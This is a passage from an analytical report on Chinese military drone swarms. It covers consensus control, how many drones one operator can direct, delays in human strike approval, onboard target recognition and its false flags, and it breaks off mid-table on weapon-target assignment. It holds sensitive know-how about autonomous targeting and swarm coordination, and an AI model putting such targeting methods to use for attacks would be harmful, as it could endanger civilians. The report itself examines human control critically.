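The simplest consensus rule takes one line:

new value = old value + ε × (the sum of each neighbor's value minus the drone's own)

ε (epsilon) is a small number that sets how far a drone moves its own value toward its neighbors' values at each step. The value can be anything the drones need to agree on, such as a heading or an altitude.

Suppose drones A, B and C fly in a line, and A and C can each communicate only with B. Their headings are 0, 30 and 90 degrees, and ε is 1/3. A is 30 degrees short of B, so it turns a third of that, to 10. C is 60 degrees past B and turns back 20, to 70. B differs from A by −30 and from C by +60. These add up to 30, so B turns a third of that, to 40.

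The table continues the calculation. The last two columns show what happens to B and C if a person holds A at 0 and the others keep following the rule.

| Step | A | B | C | B, with A held at 0 | C, with A held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| 10 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 12 | 20 |
| Eventually | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

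Left to themselves, the drones settle on 40 degrees, the average of their starting headings. Whenever A turns toward B, B turns toward A by the same amount, so the sum of the headings stays at 120. In the earlier flocking example, the averaging rule gave the drones in the middle more influence than those at the ends. Here all drones have equal influence, so if one of five swerved 40 degrees, the group would settle at 8 degrees whichever drone it was.

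If ε were 1, B's heading would go from 30 to 60, then to 0, then to 120, and the swings would keep growing. A commander who is told only that the drones "reach agreement" therefore doesn't know whether they will with the chosen ε, or how long it will take.

Once a person holds A's heading at 0, A is the leader, and B and C eventually take the same heading although neither was ordered to follow it. Anyone who controls A can therefore steer the whole group. C needs 22 steps to come within 4 degrees of A's heading. If the person held B at 0 instead, C would need only eight, because it communicates with B directly.

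However, under this rule the other drones follow a fixed heading whether an officer set it or a fault caused it. If A's compass stuck at 0 and A kept reporting that heading, the others would follow it. If an officer meanwhile held C at 90, B would settle at 45, a heading nobody had chosen.

Drones could use the same rule to agree on what they are looking at. If three drones scored the crane truck at 70, 50 and 45 percent likely to be a launcher, they would agree on the average, 55. That is below the 60 percent threshold in the invented example, so the truck would be safe. Averaging would have corrected one drone's mistake, but it would not help if all three ran software that misreads a folded boom and scored the truck at 70. An officer who saw only the agreed score of 55 wouldn't know that one drone had been fairly sure and the others had not.

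### What Chinese patents and papers describe

The China Aerospace Studies Institute, which published Emilie Stewart's survey of Chinese swarm inventions in October 2023, has used Scharre's models to sort patents and papers with PLA affiliations. It judged that Chinese swarms probably still use centralized control. In the patents, though, consensus was among the most common models and emergent coordination was the rarest.

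These findings are compatible, because a patent has to claim something new. Even if most working swarms have a ground station that sends each drone its orders, the idea is old, so inventors have little reason to file for it. A new way for drones to reach agreement is easier to patent. The patent count is therefore better evidence of where engineers are looking for improvements than of how the PLA's drones fly today.

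Unpredictability may be a more practical reason that emergent coordination is rare. Scharre warns that the specific actions of an entirely decentralized swarm may not be predictable in advance. An inventor would find it hard to promise a result that the swarm's rules don't guarantee, and an army that expects a commander to answer for every strike would be reluctant to buy such a swarm.

A 2023 patent from Guangzhou's electricity supplier, listed by the patent research company GreyB, provides a civilian example of centralized control. It describes a management center that directs a fleet of drones and, when one develops a fault, sends a backup to take over its work. The fleet can therefore withstand the loss of a drone, but it depends entirely on the center.

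Patsnap, which sells patent-search software, says Chinese institutions began to file methods for distributed task planning between 2020 and 2022. Its example is a 2022 filing by North China University of Technology that uses coalition games. In such a game, each player joins the group where it does best by some measure, and the grouping is stable once no player gains by switching. Drones could use this method to divide up work by negotiation, which is closest to Scharre's consensus model. Neither patent is evidence about a weapon, and the method could be used to assign power-line inspections as well as attacks.

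The clearest academic case of the leader pattern is Duan and Luo's 2017 work on drone flocks with a pigeon-like hierarchy. A 2024 review by He Ming, Chen Haotian and colleagues combines several patterns. The team, which included researchers from the PLA's Army Engineering University and Duan of Beihang, divided bird-inspired control into three techniques: controlling a swarm in layers, controlling how its members interact, and controlling their behavior. They also proposed "phase-transition" control. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a whole system, as when water freezes, so the term suggests a swarm that can switch from one collective behavior to another.

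A swarm that changes its control pattern in flight would fit Scharre's advice. He thought the best swarm would use bandwidth when it was available and decide locally when it was not. He also described research on computer strategy games in which separate programs handled strategy, the movement of squads, and tactics within each squad. For real swarms, he suggested that drones could coordinate their tactics by reacting to one another, software could direct the squads centrally, and people could make the strategic decisions. A person might then decide to attack the air defenses in a valley without ever seeing the individual launchers.

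The Chinese demonstrations of 2026 also seem to mix types of control. CETC's Atlas has a command vehicle, which suggests central tasking, but its drones also reportedly avoid one another in flight. The drones in the NUDT test reportedly negotiated among themselves under an operator's direction. 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong drone swarm* adds that they can keep operating without contact with the operator. If so, the swarm can't depend entirely on a central planner on the ground. None of these accounts explains which messages go where.

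CETC's 2016 description of its network as "centerless" does not show how the drones were controlled. A network has no center if any two drones can exchange messages without going through a hub, but one drone, or a laptop on the ground, could still issue all the orders.

### Where human approval fits in

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that people can still control a distributed swarm, though they accept that in some circumstances nobody may. They distinguish between the orders people give, the architecture that distributes tasks, and the methods the drones use to coordinate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) draw a similar distinction in *Miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms*, a review from China's NUDT, which lists system architecture and swarm command and control as separate technical problems, alongside networking, planning and others.

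In the hills example, suppose 40 drones have no leader and reach every decision by consensus. They agree that an object is a launcher and on which drone is best placed to attack it. The designers can then require that drone to wait for an officer's approval, which other drones could relay. Selection and assignment are distributed, but a person still authorizes the attack. The designers could also leave out the approval requirement without changing anything else about how the drones cooperate.

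Conversely, a computer at a central station could select all the targets and send out the orders without the officer there taking any part. That swarm would be completely centralized, but humans would have less control over each strike than in a leaderless swarm that waits for their approval. In one of Scharre's examples, several people share the work of controlling a swarm, and one of them approves high-risk actions such as the use of force. That role could exist under any of his four models, though it would be hardest to fit into a swarm whose drones exchange no messages.

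Still, the architecture affects how well human control works. Suppose a message reaches 38 of the 40 drones. If the drones need approval to attack, the two that missed the message hold their fire. If they may attack until ordered to stop, those two could keep attacking after the officer has called off the attack. A central station has the same problem when a link fails, but it can track which drones have acknowledged the order. The designers of a leaderless swarm have to build in a way to collect those acknowledgments.

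Limits on the number of strikes are also harder to enforce without a central controller. An officer might permit six strikes on launchers and rely on the drones to keep a shared count. If a ridge cuts the swarm into two groups that can't communicate, each group may still have six strikes left by its own count, and together they could carry out 12. To prevent this, the designers could give each group a fixed share of the strikes before launch, but then one group might find five launchers and have only three strikes to use.

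## How one person directs many drones

One soldier cannot pilot 200 drones, because a pilot has to keep making small corrections. If the soldier steered each drone for half a second, each would be corrected only once every 100 seconds. At 100 kilometers an hour, it would fly almost three kilometers in that time. Software therefore has to fly the drones. The soldier's remaining control over targets depends largely on how long each decision takes.

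### What the ratio counts

The operator-to-swarm ratio, the number of drones one person supposedly directs, is easy to inflate. A single computer commanded all 1,218 drones in Intel's 2018 light show. If one person started the program, its ratio was six times the one CCTV claimed for NUDT, but that person had nothing to decide once the drones took off.

The ratio can also count command nodes instead of people. According to ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), the PLA has discussed since at least 2020 how AI could let a single command node coordinate dozens of drones at once. A command node could be one soldier with a tablet or a vehicle with several officers at screens.

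The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects AI-enabled swarms to let the PLA fly more drones without more personnel or training, and perhaps with less of both. This is plausible for operators, but people still have to load, launch and repair the drones, and more drones mean more of that work.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once "fan-out." Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two times. For drones, their formula amounts to:

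drones per operator = (time a drone can be left alone ÷ time each contact takes) + 1

Suppose each drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of the operator's attention. After attending to one drone, the operator has time to attend to six others before the first needs attention again, so one person can handle seven. A drone that needs constant steering can be left alone for almost no time, so by the same calculation one person can handle barely more than one.

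To handle 200 drones with 10-second contacts, an operator would need to leave each one alone for 1,990 seconds, or about 33 minutes. With one-second contacts, that time falls to a little over three minutes, but one second is hardly enough to look at a picture and make a decision. Outsiders can't check the Chinese ratios this way because they don't know how long the drones can operate without attention.

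How long a drone can be left alone also depends on its task. Olsen and Goodrich measure this as the time until a robot's performance falls below an acceptable minimum, and they expect it to shrink as the task gets harder. A drone that only has to stay in formation might need no attention for half an hour, but it might need help within a minute once it has to tell launchers from crane trucks. One operator could then manage 200 drones on the way to the target area but only seven while they identify targets. The number of drones one person can manage in a formation flight is therefore a poor guide to how many that person could manage in an attack.

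The ratio can also rise without more getting done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to run into trouble, so its operator can ignore it for longer. Very detailed orders have a similar drawback, since the formula gives only three drones per operator if an order keeps a drone busy for an hour but takes half an hour to write.

The formula also tends to overestimate how many drones an operator can handle, because contacts get longer as the number of drones grows. The operator has to remember what each drone was doing before giving it a new order. If this lengthens each contact from 10 seconds to 15, the operator can handle five drones instead of seven.

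Contacts are hard to time directly because nobody can see when an operator is thinking about a drone. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many robots a person could keep active and how long each stayed active, then used the formula to calculate the effort each contact took. A manufacturer could do the same for a swarm, and the result would be more informative than the number of drones launched.

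Reported fan-outs range from two or three operators for a single robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots, far below the Chinese ratios of 96 or 200 drones per operator. But *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* notes that the formula is for machines that work independently. In a swarm, the operator can contact a group instead of a single drone, so an operator who can handle seven contacts could direct seven groups of 30, or 210 drones. The Chinese ratios are therefore not absurd, but they imply that the operator makes decisions about groups and software decides what each drone does.

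### Ten seconds per strike

Approval is harder to speed up than steering, because the officer has to look at a picture before deciding. Suppose all 48 drones from one launch vehicle attack, each needs its own approval, and one officer takes 10 seconds for each. The last approval comes after eight minutes. For 200 drones, it comes after more than 33 minutes.

By then many of the pictures would be useless. A launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour covers more than five kilometers in eight minutes and about 22 in 33 minutes, so it could have left the 10-by-20-kilometer search area. To approve 200 strikes within two minutes, the PLA would need 17 officers working in parallel, and it could no longer claim that one person was in control.

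For one officer to direct a fast swarm attack, the officer has to approve strikes in larger batches. Approving drones in groups of eight would cut 48 decisions to six and the time to one minute. This is reasonable if all eight drones are attacking the same launcher, but if they are attacking eight different objects, the officer has little more than a second to check each one. With a target list, the officer checks the targets before launch. Authorizing strikes within an area takes a single decision, and requiring no approval is the quickest option.

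However, the size of a swarm matters less than the number of targets it attacks at once. In the hills example, the software labels nine objects as launchers. An officer could look at all nine in 90 seconds, whether the swarm has 40 drones or 200. Two or three drones could attack each approved target, while most of the others might be scouting, jamming or acting as decoys. One person can direct many drones and still approve every target, provided that the swarm strikes a few targets at a time and not dozens. This is realistic for a swarm searching for six launchers. Approval would be much harder to keep up if swarms fought each other, with targets appearing and disappearing in seconds.

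### What the operator does

Chinese descriptions mostly present the operator as a supervisor, like the NUDT researchers watching their status screen. The trade site DroneXL infers that the operator in that test sets objectives and monitors, while algorithms handle flight paths, collision avoidance and the division of tasks. The broadcast did not show this, but it is hard to see how else one person could direct many drones.

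DroneXL adds that if the automation failed in flight, nobody could take control of 200 flight paths. The operator could still order the drones to turn back or land, if they could receive the order and carry it out. So "the operator can intervene" probably means that the operator can stop or redirect the swarm, not take over from the software when it does its job badly.

According to the site, the test almost certainly also took place under clear skies, with coordinates mapped beforehand. Such conditions would raise the ratio, since an operator can leave drones alone for longer when little unexpected happens.

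Engineers at a Chinese state aviation institute described the division of work more fully in 2018. Their operator assigns missions, adjusts decisions and has the highest priority in the system, while the drones carry out tasks with as much autonomy as the operator allows. They would have a lot in routine tasks and little in safety-critical or unfamiliar ones, where the operator would do most of the work. A swarm could therefore fly to the hills by itself but need far more human attention when it finds something that may be a launcher. This arrangement is sensible, but the operator's work comes in bursts, so there have to be enough staff for the busiest few minutes.

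More recently, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Prototyping of UAV swarm control software*, reviewed earlier research, interviewed experts and designed an interface with an AI module for controlling large swarms of mixed drones. It was a rough prototype for testing the layout and didn't control any aircraft. Reviewers who checked its usability put overall satisfaction at 89 percent. One fault they found, which they rated as moderately severe, was that warnings didn't stand out enough.

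That fault could matter more than the overall score for an operator who is supposed to watch and intervene. If a small yellow icon is the only sign that the software is unsure about a truck, an operator watching dozens of other icons may never look at it.

Ma's *China's Fixed-Wing Drone Swarm Sets Another Record*, published in the *Global Times*, reported that CETC would hold a drone swarm contest in June 2018 that barred human intervention from takeoff to landing. In one event, the drones would have to search a set area, identify real targets using criteria set by the organizers, and hit them, losing points if they hit a false one.

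The contest shows that CETC was interested in drones that could go from search to strike without human help, and that it considered this extremely difficult. But it was a contest, so it doesn't show that the PLA wants to fight this way. The organizers could also penalize mistakes with points, because no crane truck driver was at risk.

### Touch, voice and gesture

Much of the research on the operator aims to shorten each contact with the drones. In a simulator, the 2018 institute engineers compared giving orders by touchscreen, by gesturing to a camera, by voice, and by a system that combined all three. Ten adults, aged 22 to 35, trained for two hours and then guided one to four simulated drones around bad air, no-fly zones and moving objects. The table gives the reaction time and the share of correct commands.

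| Control method | One drone | Four drones |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | 1.05 seconds, 96% | 4.5 seconds, 89% |
| Gesture | 1.28 seconds, 93% | 4.0 seconds, 80% |
| Voice | 1.4 seconds, 93% | 3.8 seconds, 85% |
| All three combined | 1.6 seconds, 93% | 3.0 seconds, 90% |

With one drone, a touch screen was the fastest and most accurate method. The combined system was fastest only with two or more drones, and with four it was barely more accurate than touch. The engineers concluded that an operator could control more than four drones, but they reported results for no more than four. Every method got slower and less accurate as drones were added, so the experiment offers little support for ratios of 96 or 200 drones per operator.

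The errors would matter more if people used such a system to approve strikes. At 90 percent accuracy, it would get about five of 48 answers wrong, and could misread some refusals as approvals. The engineers designed the system so that when two readings of a command are almost equally likely, it shows both and flags the uncertainty. They also held that a system should not act on a command it cannot identify exactly. For a strike, this would mean holding fire until the officer repeats the answer, which adds to the delay.

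*Multimodal Fusion of Voice and Gesture Data for UAV Control* describes a system that combines speech and gestures. By changing how much weight it gave to each, the system reached an accuracy of 95.88 percent, higher than either method alone, but it still got about one command in 24 wrong. The tests used virtual aircraft.

Simulators are common in this field partly because real flights cost so much. *Integrated UAV Swarm and Human-Machine Interaction Platform* (Hu) cites the high cost and risk of physical experiments as a reason to train people on a simulated swarm. Hu's platform, which also recognizes gestures, comes from a civilian water agency in Wuhan. For comparison, *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes American work in DARPA's program on swarms in cities. It argues that people still need to command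 a swarm before and during a mission, however autonomous it is.

Touch lets an operator draw on a map, an advantage that reaction times don't measure. Someone who sketches a line around a school can see which buildings are inside it before telling the drones to stay out. Speech is better for priorities and exceptions, such as "search the eastern side first and leave anything near the school alone." A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, could turn that sentence into settings. But it would have to convert "near" into a number of meters, and the operator would notice a poor choice of distance only if the interface drew the resulting boundary on the map.

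### Muscles, eyes and brain signals

NUDT has tried more unusual ways for a person to direct a swarm. *DVRP-MHSI* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a research platform on which people directed small ground robots. The paper notes that a swarm's collective behavior is hard to predict and control, and argues that a person makes it more predictable by contributing intuition and knowledge that the robots lack.

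In one setup, sensors on the operator's muscles recognized five gestures, which moved ten robots after a delay of about half a second. In another, three robots followed a path that the operator traced by eye. A third setup used brain signals to select one of 40 areas on a screen. Systems like this usually make each area flicker at its own rate, so that software can identify from the brain's response which one the person is looking at. Zhu and colleagues give no accuracy figures, so their work shows that these channels can carry a command but not how often errors occur. The robots were also ground robots, which can stop safely if a command doesn't get through.

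Five gestures are enough to cover the commands "left," "right," "spread out," "gather" and "stop." The operator can also use them to pick a target, but only from choices the software has already prepared. Suppose the screen shows the 30 possible vehicles in the hills, each with a number. Two gestures in a row give only 25 combinations, but three give 125, so the operator could pick any of the 30 with three gestures and a total delay of about a second and a half.

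The operator can't use gestures to give the software new information. If the software has labeled a crane truck a launcher, no combination of the five gestures means "that is a crane with its boom folded" unless an engineer defined one in advance. The operator can leave the crane out but can't explain why, so the software may propose it again a minute later.

The scope of the operator's permission depends on what the software shows in the 40 areas of the screen. If together they showed the whole 200-square-kilometer search zone, each would cover five square kilometers. Selecting one and ordering an attack would then authorize an attack anywhere in those five square kilometers, even though it might feel to the operator like pointing at a target. If each area instead showed a close-up of one object, the same brain signal would approve a strike on that object alone.

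These channels may still be useful to a soldier whose hands are busy, or for an order to stop. But they save the most time on simple commands, which take up little of the time needed to approve a strike. An officer who takes 10 seconds to work out whether a truck is a launcher gains very little by answering in half a second instead of one.

### Overload and trust in the software

Some in the PLA doubt that one person can manage many drones. One warning in its literature is that commanding many unmanned systems at once "is very likely to cause chaos." In *China National Defense Daily*, Dong Jianmin similarly complained about information overload. Research on people supervising several robots supports the concern. Some studies found that workload can rise with each robot added, and that switching between robots can make supervisors less aware of what is going on.

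The usual way to reduce the operator's workload is to have software do more of the work and make recommendations on the rest. This creates a risk that the operator will accept those recommendations without checking them.

In a 1999 experiment, the American psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually, but not always, right. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students were more likely to miss it than those without the aid. Many also followed the aid's advice when it was wrong, even though their accurate instruments contradicted it.

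The participants were students with little at stake, and a trained officer deciding whether to kill someone might be more careful. But the students had accurate instruments, whereas an officer looking at nine identical red triangles on a map has nothing to check the software's advice against. Overreliance could also get worse as the software improves. If it is right about 47 objects out of 48, the officer may approve correct labels for several minutes before the crane truck appears, and by then approving may have become a habit.

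Too little trust also causes problems. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The further the operator's estimate was from the robot's real ability, the further the number of robots they handled fell below what was possible.

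In the earlier example, trusting the drones too little or too much reduces the number that one operator can use effectively. The drones can manage alone for 60 seconds, so one operator could handle seven. An operator who trusts them for only 20 seconds checks them too often and can handle only three. An operator who trusts them for two minutes leaves each drone without the help it needs for the second minute. If that operator has seven drones, on average fewer than four are working properly at any moment.

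Training can correct either mistake, but only if operators find out when the software was wrong. The institute engineers also suggested setting the drones' autonomy partly by the operator's physical state. Presumably the drones would act more autonomously when the operator was tired. That would keep the mission going, but software would make more of the decisions just when the operator was least able to notice a bad one.

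Neither the ratio of drones to operators nor a count of approved strikes shows whether officers check the pictures they are sent, because an officer who taps "approve" without looking produces the same record as one who checks every picture. An army could find out more by mixing in pictures with known answers during exercises. If officers handling nine requests reject a planted picture of a crane truck and officers handling 48 approve it, the army has learned roughly how many strikes one person can check before approving them.

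## Target recognition on board the drone

In automatic target recognition, software detects and classifies objects in sensor data without a person looking. It has usually labeled a supposed launcher before an officer sees the picture. Chinese military research on automatic target recognition is older than drone swarms. NUDT already had a laboratory named after it in 2003, when Wang, Fan and colleagues combined two kinds of satellite data to identify targets (*Data Fusion Based on Spaceborne Electronic and Imaging Reconnaissance Information*). Recognition software now fits on a small drone, so the drone can keep labeling objects when nobody on the ground can see its pictures.

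### From picture to label

The software shrinks each image from the drone's camera to a standard size. A neural network then draws boxes around candidate objects and gives each box a class, such as "launcher," and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold and removes duplicate boxes around the same object. A tracker can then link the boxes from one image to the next, so that the software doesn't count a moving truck as a new object in each image.

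*A Generative Adversarial Network-Based Method for Intelligent Detection of Military Targets* (Li, Tang and Shi, August 2026) describes most of this sequence for a small onboard computer. The system outputs the target's class, its location and an alarm.

The network can only assign the classes its engineers gave it. If these are all military, a crane truck has no correct label, and the best result is a score too low to pass the filter. A launcher score of 70 percent does not necessarily mean that 70 percent of objects with that score are launchers. Engineers have to test whether it does, and the result may change when the drone moves from a desert range to a port. If a launcher drives behind a crane truck, the tracker may also follow the wrong vehicle when they separate.

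### Locking on, searching and ranking

"Autonomous target recognition" can refer to three quite different jobs.

In the first case, a person marks an object on a screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. The person has chosen the target, even if the radio link fails a second later. The drone can hit something else if the software loses track of the object, but that would be a failure to carry out the person's choice.

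In the second, a person names a class and the software looks for members of it. The software picks the particular object, as it does when it has permission to attack a class of targets. CETC's Atlas may have been doing this when it picked out a command vehicle on a test range.

In the third, the software also ranks what it finds by value. Suppose an engineer gives command vehicles a value of 10 and launchers a value of 8, and the software multiplies each value by its confidence in the identification. A real command vehicle identified with 50 percent confidence gets 5 points. The crane truck, mislabeled as a launcher with 70 percent confidence, gets 5.6 and goes to the top of the list. The engineer set the values, but the software ranked the crane truck above the command vehicle without a person making that choice.

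A person still chooses the particular target when the drone only locks on to it. If the drone searches for targets or ranks them, a person can make that choice only if the design includes a step for approving each object before the strike.

### Why half the flags can be wrong

Suppose a swarm photographs 100 vehicles, five of which are launchers. Its software detects 90 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of other vehicles. On average, it flags 4.5 of the five launchers and 4.75 of the other 95 vehicles. About half its flags are therefore wrong, even though an advertised detection rate of 90 percent would be accurate.

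The cause is the large number of other vehicles. The table shows how the same software would do with a different mix.

| Launchers among 100 vehicles | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 15% |

The software will therefore look much better on a test set in which half the vehicles are launchers than on a road full of civilian traffic. It would also look worse later in a search, because as the swarm destroys launchers, a growing share of the vehicles the software flags will not be launchers.

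Raising the threshold reduces false flags but causes the software to miss more launchers. If it then finds 70 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it produces on average 3.5 correct flags and about one wrong one. It also misses an average of 1.5 launchers, which may shoot down aircraft.

Li and colleagues report figures close to those in the example. Their detector found 88.9 percent of the targets in its test, and 91.2 percent of its detections were correct. The second figure depends on what else was in the test. If there had been one other object for every target, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 8.6 percent of those objects. Among 100 vehicles, five of them launchers, the same error rates would give about 4.4 correct flags and eight wrong ones, so only about a third of the flags would be correct.

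### Results on stored images

Scores like these come from comparing the software's answers with people's labels on stored images, so they don't show how well a drone would recognize targets while shaking in the wind over unfamiliar terrain.

Real pictures of military targets are also scarce. To get more training data, Li and colleagues trained one network to generate pictures of tanks, armored vehicles, ships and aircraft, then trained the detector on a mixture of real and generated pictures. They kept a generated picture only if another program recognized its class with at least 85 percent confidence. This filter removes bad pictures, but it may also remove the ambiguous ones that are most useful for training, such as a tank half hidden by a barn.

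Civilian drone pictures are much easier to get. Researchers at Tianjin University built VisDrone, a large collection of drone images that is now a common test for detectors. *Airborne electro-optical target recognition algorithms* (Huang, Zhang and Weng, 2025), a Chinese review of the field, lists results from the VisDrone contests up to 2021. The measure is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 percent and rewards a detector for finding objects, avoiding false alarms and drawing boxes that fit. The best entry scored 39.4 percent, or 65.3 percent if a loosely fitting box counted as correct. Newer detectors have probably improved on this.

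By contrast, the review lists a ship detector that scored 98.6 percent. The two tests used different images and may not have been equally strict, so the size of the gap means little. But the lower score for ground targets fits the review's assessment that they have the most complex backgrounds. Ground targets stand among trees, shadows and buildings, often partly hidden or camouflaged, while a ship usually has only water around it. A high score on ships is therefore weak evidence that a swarm can recognize targets on land.

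Huang and colleagues say that Chinese researchers have plenty of hand-labeled images, but that the labels vary in quality and consistency. If one person labels a folded crane "truck" and another labels it "launcher," the detector learns from conflicting labels.

### Small computers, bad weather and decoys

A small drone can't carry a large computer or the battery to run it. For this reason, *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026), which used VisDrone in its experiments, concentrated on the small and medium versions of popular detectors. Chinese engineers put a lot of work into shrinking neural networks, and Huang and colleagues count this among the engineers' strengths.

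Speed no longer seems to be the main obstacle. The detector by Li and colleagues processed 106 images a second on a small computer made by Nvidia, the American chip company. *Infrared Small Target Detection Enhanced by Multi-Dimensional Fusion Attention* describes a system for finding small, warm objects that processed about 21 images a second on embedded hardware, taking 46.7 milliseconds for each. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers only 1.3 meters in that time.

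Detail is harder to preserve. Li and colleagues' detector works on images 640 pixels wide. If the image covers 320 meters of ground from side to side, each pixel covers half a meter. A 12-meter truck is then 24 pixels long, and a crane boom one meter wide is only two pixels across, which leaves very little detail to distinguish the boom from a missile tube. The drone can fly lower to capture more detail, but then it sees less ground and is easier to shoot down.

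Fog, darkness and camouflage hide more of the detail. The usual remedy is to combine sensors, for example by adding an infrared camera, which detects heat. Huang and colleagues report heavy Chinese investment in such combinations to make up for what a single sensor misses in bad weather.

The PLA has also asked for help with target recognition. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026) examines more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI-related products and services from 2023 and 2024. In some, the PLA asked for ways to remove background clutter from sensor data and help missiles distinguish targets from clutter. In another, it sought better "target recognition and de-camouflaging of camouflaged personnel." Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they are better evidence of experiments than of equipment in service. CSET, the Georgetown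 University research center that published the study, had already found target recognition for autonomous vehicles among the PLA's AI priorities in contracts from 2020.

Decoys are a different problem, because an enemy builds them to resemble the target. *MFA-Net* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) names decoys as a weakness of target recognition in anti-ship missiles. Their network combines radar, infrared and intercepted radio signals, and they trained it on deliberately disturbed data. They report an overall score of 0.8531, but this combines accuracy, resistance to interference and speed, so it doesn't show how often decoys fooled the system. TechRadar's *China says new AI missile system can track US F-35s* reports another Chinese claim, that a system can recognize stealth fighters by their heat with over 90 percent accuracy, even when flares are used as decoys. Those were laboratory tests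 with simulated targets, and a flare resembles a fighter less closely than a good dummy launcher resembles a real one.

### Several drones looking at one object

A swarm has an advantage over a single drone in recognizing targets because its drones can view the same object from different sides. Huang and colleagues list combining viewpoints as a key technique for ground targets, and one of the PLA's requests was for a way to merge target tracks from several video viewpoints.

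In the example with 100 vehicles, suppose two drones examine each vehicle and the swarm flags it only if both label it a launcher. If the drones' mistakes are independent, the swarm flags about four of the five launchers and, on average, 0.24 other vehicles. The share of flagged vehicles that are launchers rises from 49 to 94 percent.

But drones that run the same software tend to share mistakes. In the worst case, they always make the same ones, so the second look adds nothing and half the flags are still wrong. A paper that reports the benefit of merging views therefore needs to include tests on objects that confuse the software, as well as on objects that one drone saw badly.

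### What manufacturers advertise

In September 2026, the Foreign Policy Research Institute described a product from Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, a small company that the institute thinks is probably seeking PLA contracts. The company says its V-4100 "AI Visual Module" has "autonomous target recognition" and fits on a 10-inch quadrotor for "AI visual strike." In the advertising the institute quotes, the company doesn't mention a person confirming the target.

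The drone is a first-person-view model, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. "Autonomous target recognition" could mean that the module only keeps the drone locked on to whatever the pilot marked, which would be useful if the link fails during the final dive. It could also mean that the module searches for targets by itself. A buyer would need to know which of these it does.

Researchers at CETC's 28th Research Institute discuss the human role more openly. In *Development Status and Key Technology Analysis of Loitering Munition*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write that recognition algorithms have improved significantly, but that operators still have to step in most of the time because the munitions have limited ability to decide for themselves in complex environments. They treat this as a shortcoming because keeping a human in the loop limits the use of large swarms.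 Ideally, in their view, the munitions would search, sort friend from foe and attack several targets by themselves. They also want swarms to rank targets by priority.

Yet the same article says that automating the flying should free operators to concentrate on finding and identifying targets, and that operators should be able to step in simply, safely and reliably. The aims of automating recognition and leaving it to operators could both hold if software takes over the flying first and recognition later. In that case, operators would help choose targets only until the software is good enough, and the article doesn't say how good it must be.

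NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, which carries a Reuters investigation, also reports some two dozen Chinese tenders and patents for drones that recognize and track targets and work in formation with little human intervention. Huang and colleagues mention a person giving final confirmation only as a feature of foreign systems, chiefly American ones. Their description of Chinese systems emphasizes delivering complete products quickly. Their comparison is a table in an engineering review, not a statement of policy, and Chinese systems may well have a confirmation step that the reviewers didn't think worth listing.

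### Civilians, surrender and protected objects

None of this Chinese work presents recognizing civilians, surrendering soldiers or protected objects as a problem to solve. Zhang and colleagues' article mentions distinguishing friend from foe, but not people or vehicles that are neither. Li and colleagues' four classes are all military. These are only a handful of papers and abstracts, so other Chinese engineers may have worked on the question.

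VisDrone's labels include pedestrians, bicycles, cars and buses, so Chinese researchers have plenty of practice at detecting civilians from the air. A lack of civilian images therefore does not explain the omission. But that work involves only finding or counting civilians. A weapon's software would also need a rule about what not to attack and a way to handle uncertainty. If an object scores 60 percent as a launcher and 35 percent as a crane truck, software that takes the highest score will ignore the real chance that it is a crane truck.

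Some protected objects would be fairly easy to add. An ambulance with a red cross on its roof is distinctive unless mud covers the cross. Surrender is much harder to recognize, because a soldier who surrenders becomes protected while still wearing the same uniform. The software would have to interpret what the soldier is doing, perhaps from a few pixels of a thermal image at night. This is a practical concern because the PLA has asked for software that finds camouflaged personnel, and finding a hidden person doesn't reveal whether that person is wounded or trying to surrender.

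*Autonomous Attack Decision-making of Missile Swarm on Ground Targets* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a paper from NUDT and a Shenzhen company, simulates loitering munitions that recognize targets and assess damage without communicating. Each munition reexamines its target at the end of its approach and decides whether to continue. This check is meant to avoid wasting munitions on targets that others have already destroyed. In principle, it could also make a munition break off if a bus had pulled up beside the target.

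## How a swarm divides targets among its drones

Once a swarm has a list of targets, a person or a computer has to decide which drone attacks which target. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. When an officer has listed six launchers to attack, solving it is mostly a matter of matching drones to launchers. But the numbers used in the calculation can also determine which objects the swarm attacks at all.

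### The formula

In the standard version, each target has a value, a number for how much the attacker wants to destroy it. Each drone has a chance p of destroying the target it attacks, so a target survives one drone with a chance of 1 − p and two drones with a chance of (1 − p)². The best assignment makes this total as small as possible:

expected surviving value = the sum, over all targets, of value × (1 − p)ⁿ

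Here n is the number of drones that attack the target. Suppose three drones, each with a 0.5 chance of success, face two targets worth 10 and 6. Sending two drones to the first target and one to the second leaves targets with an expected value of 10 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.5, or 5.5. The table shows the results for all four splits, and how they change if someone raises the second target's value to 12.

| Drones to first and second target | Surviving value if the second is worth 6 | Surviving value if the second is worth 12 |
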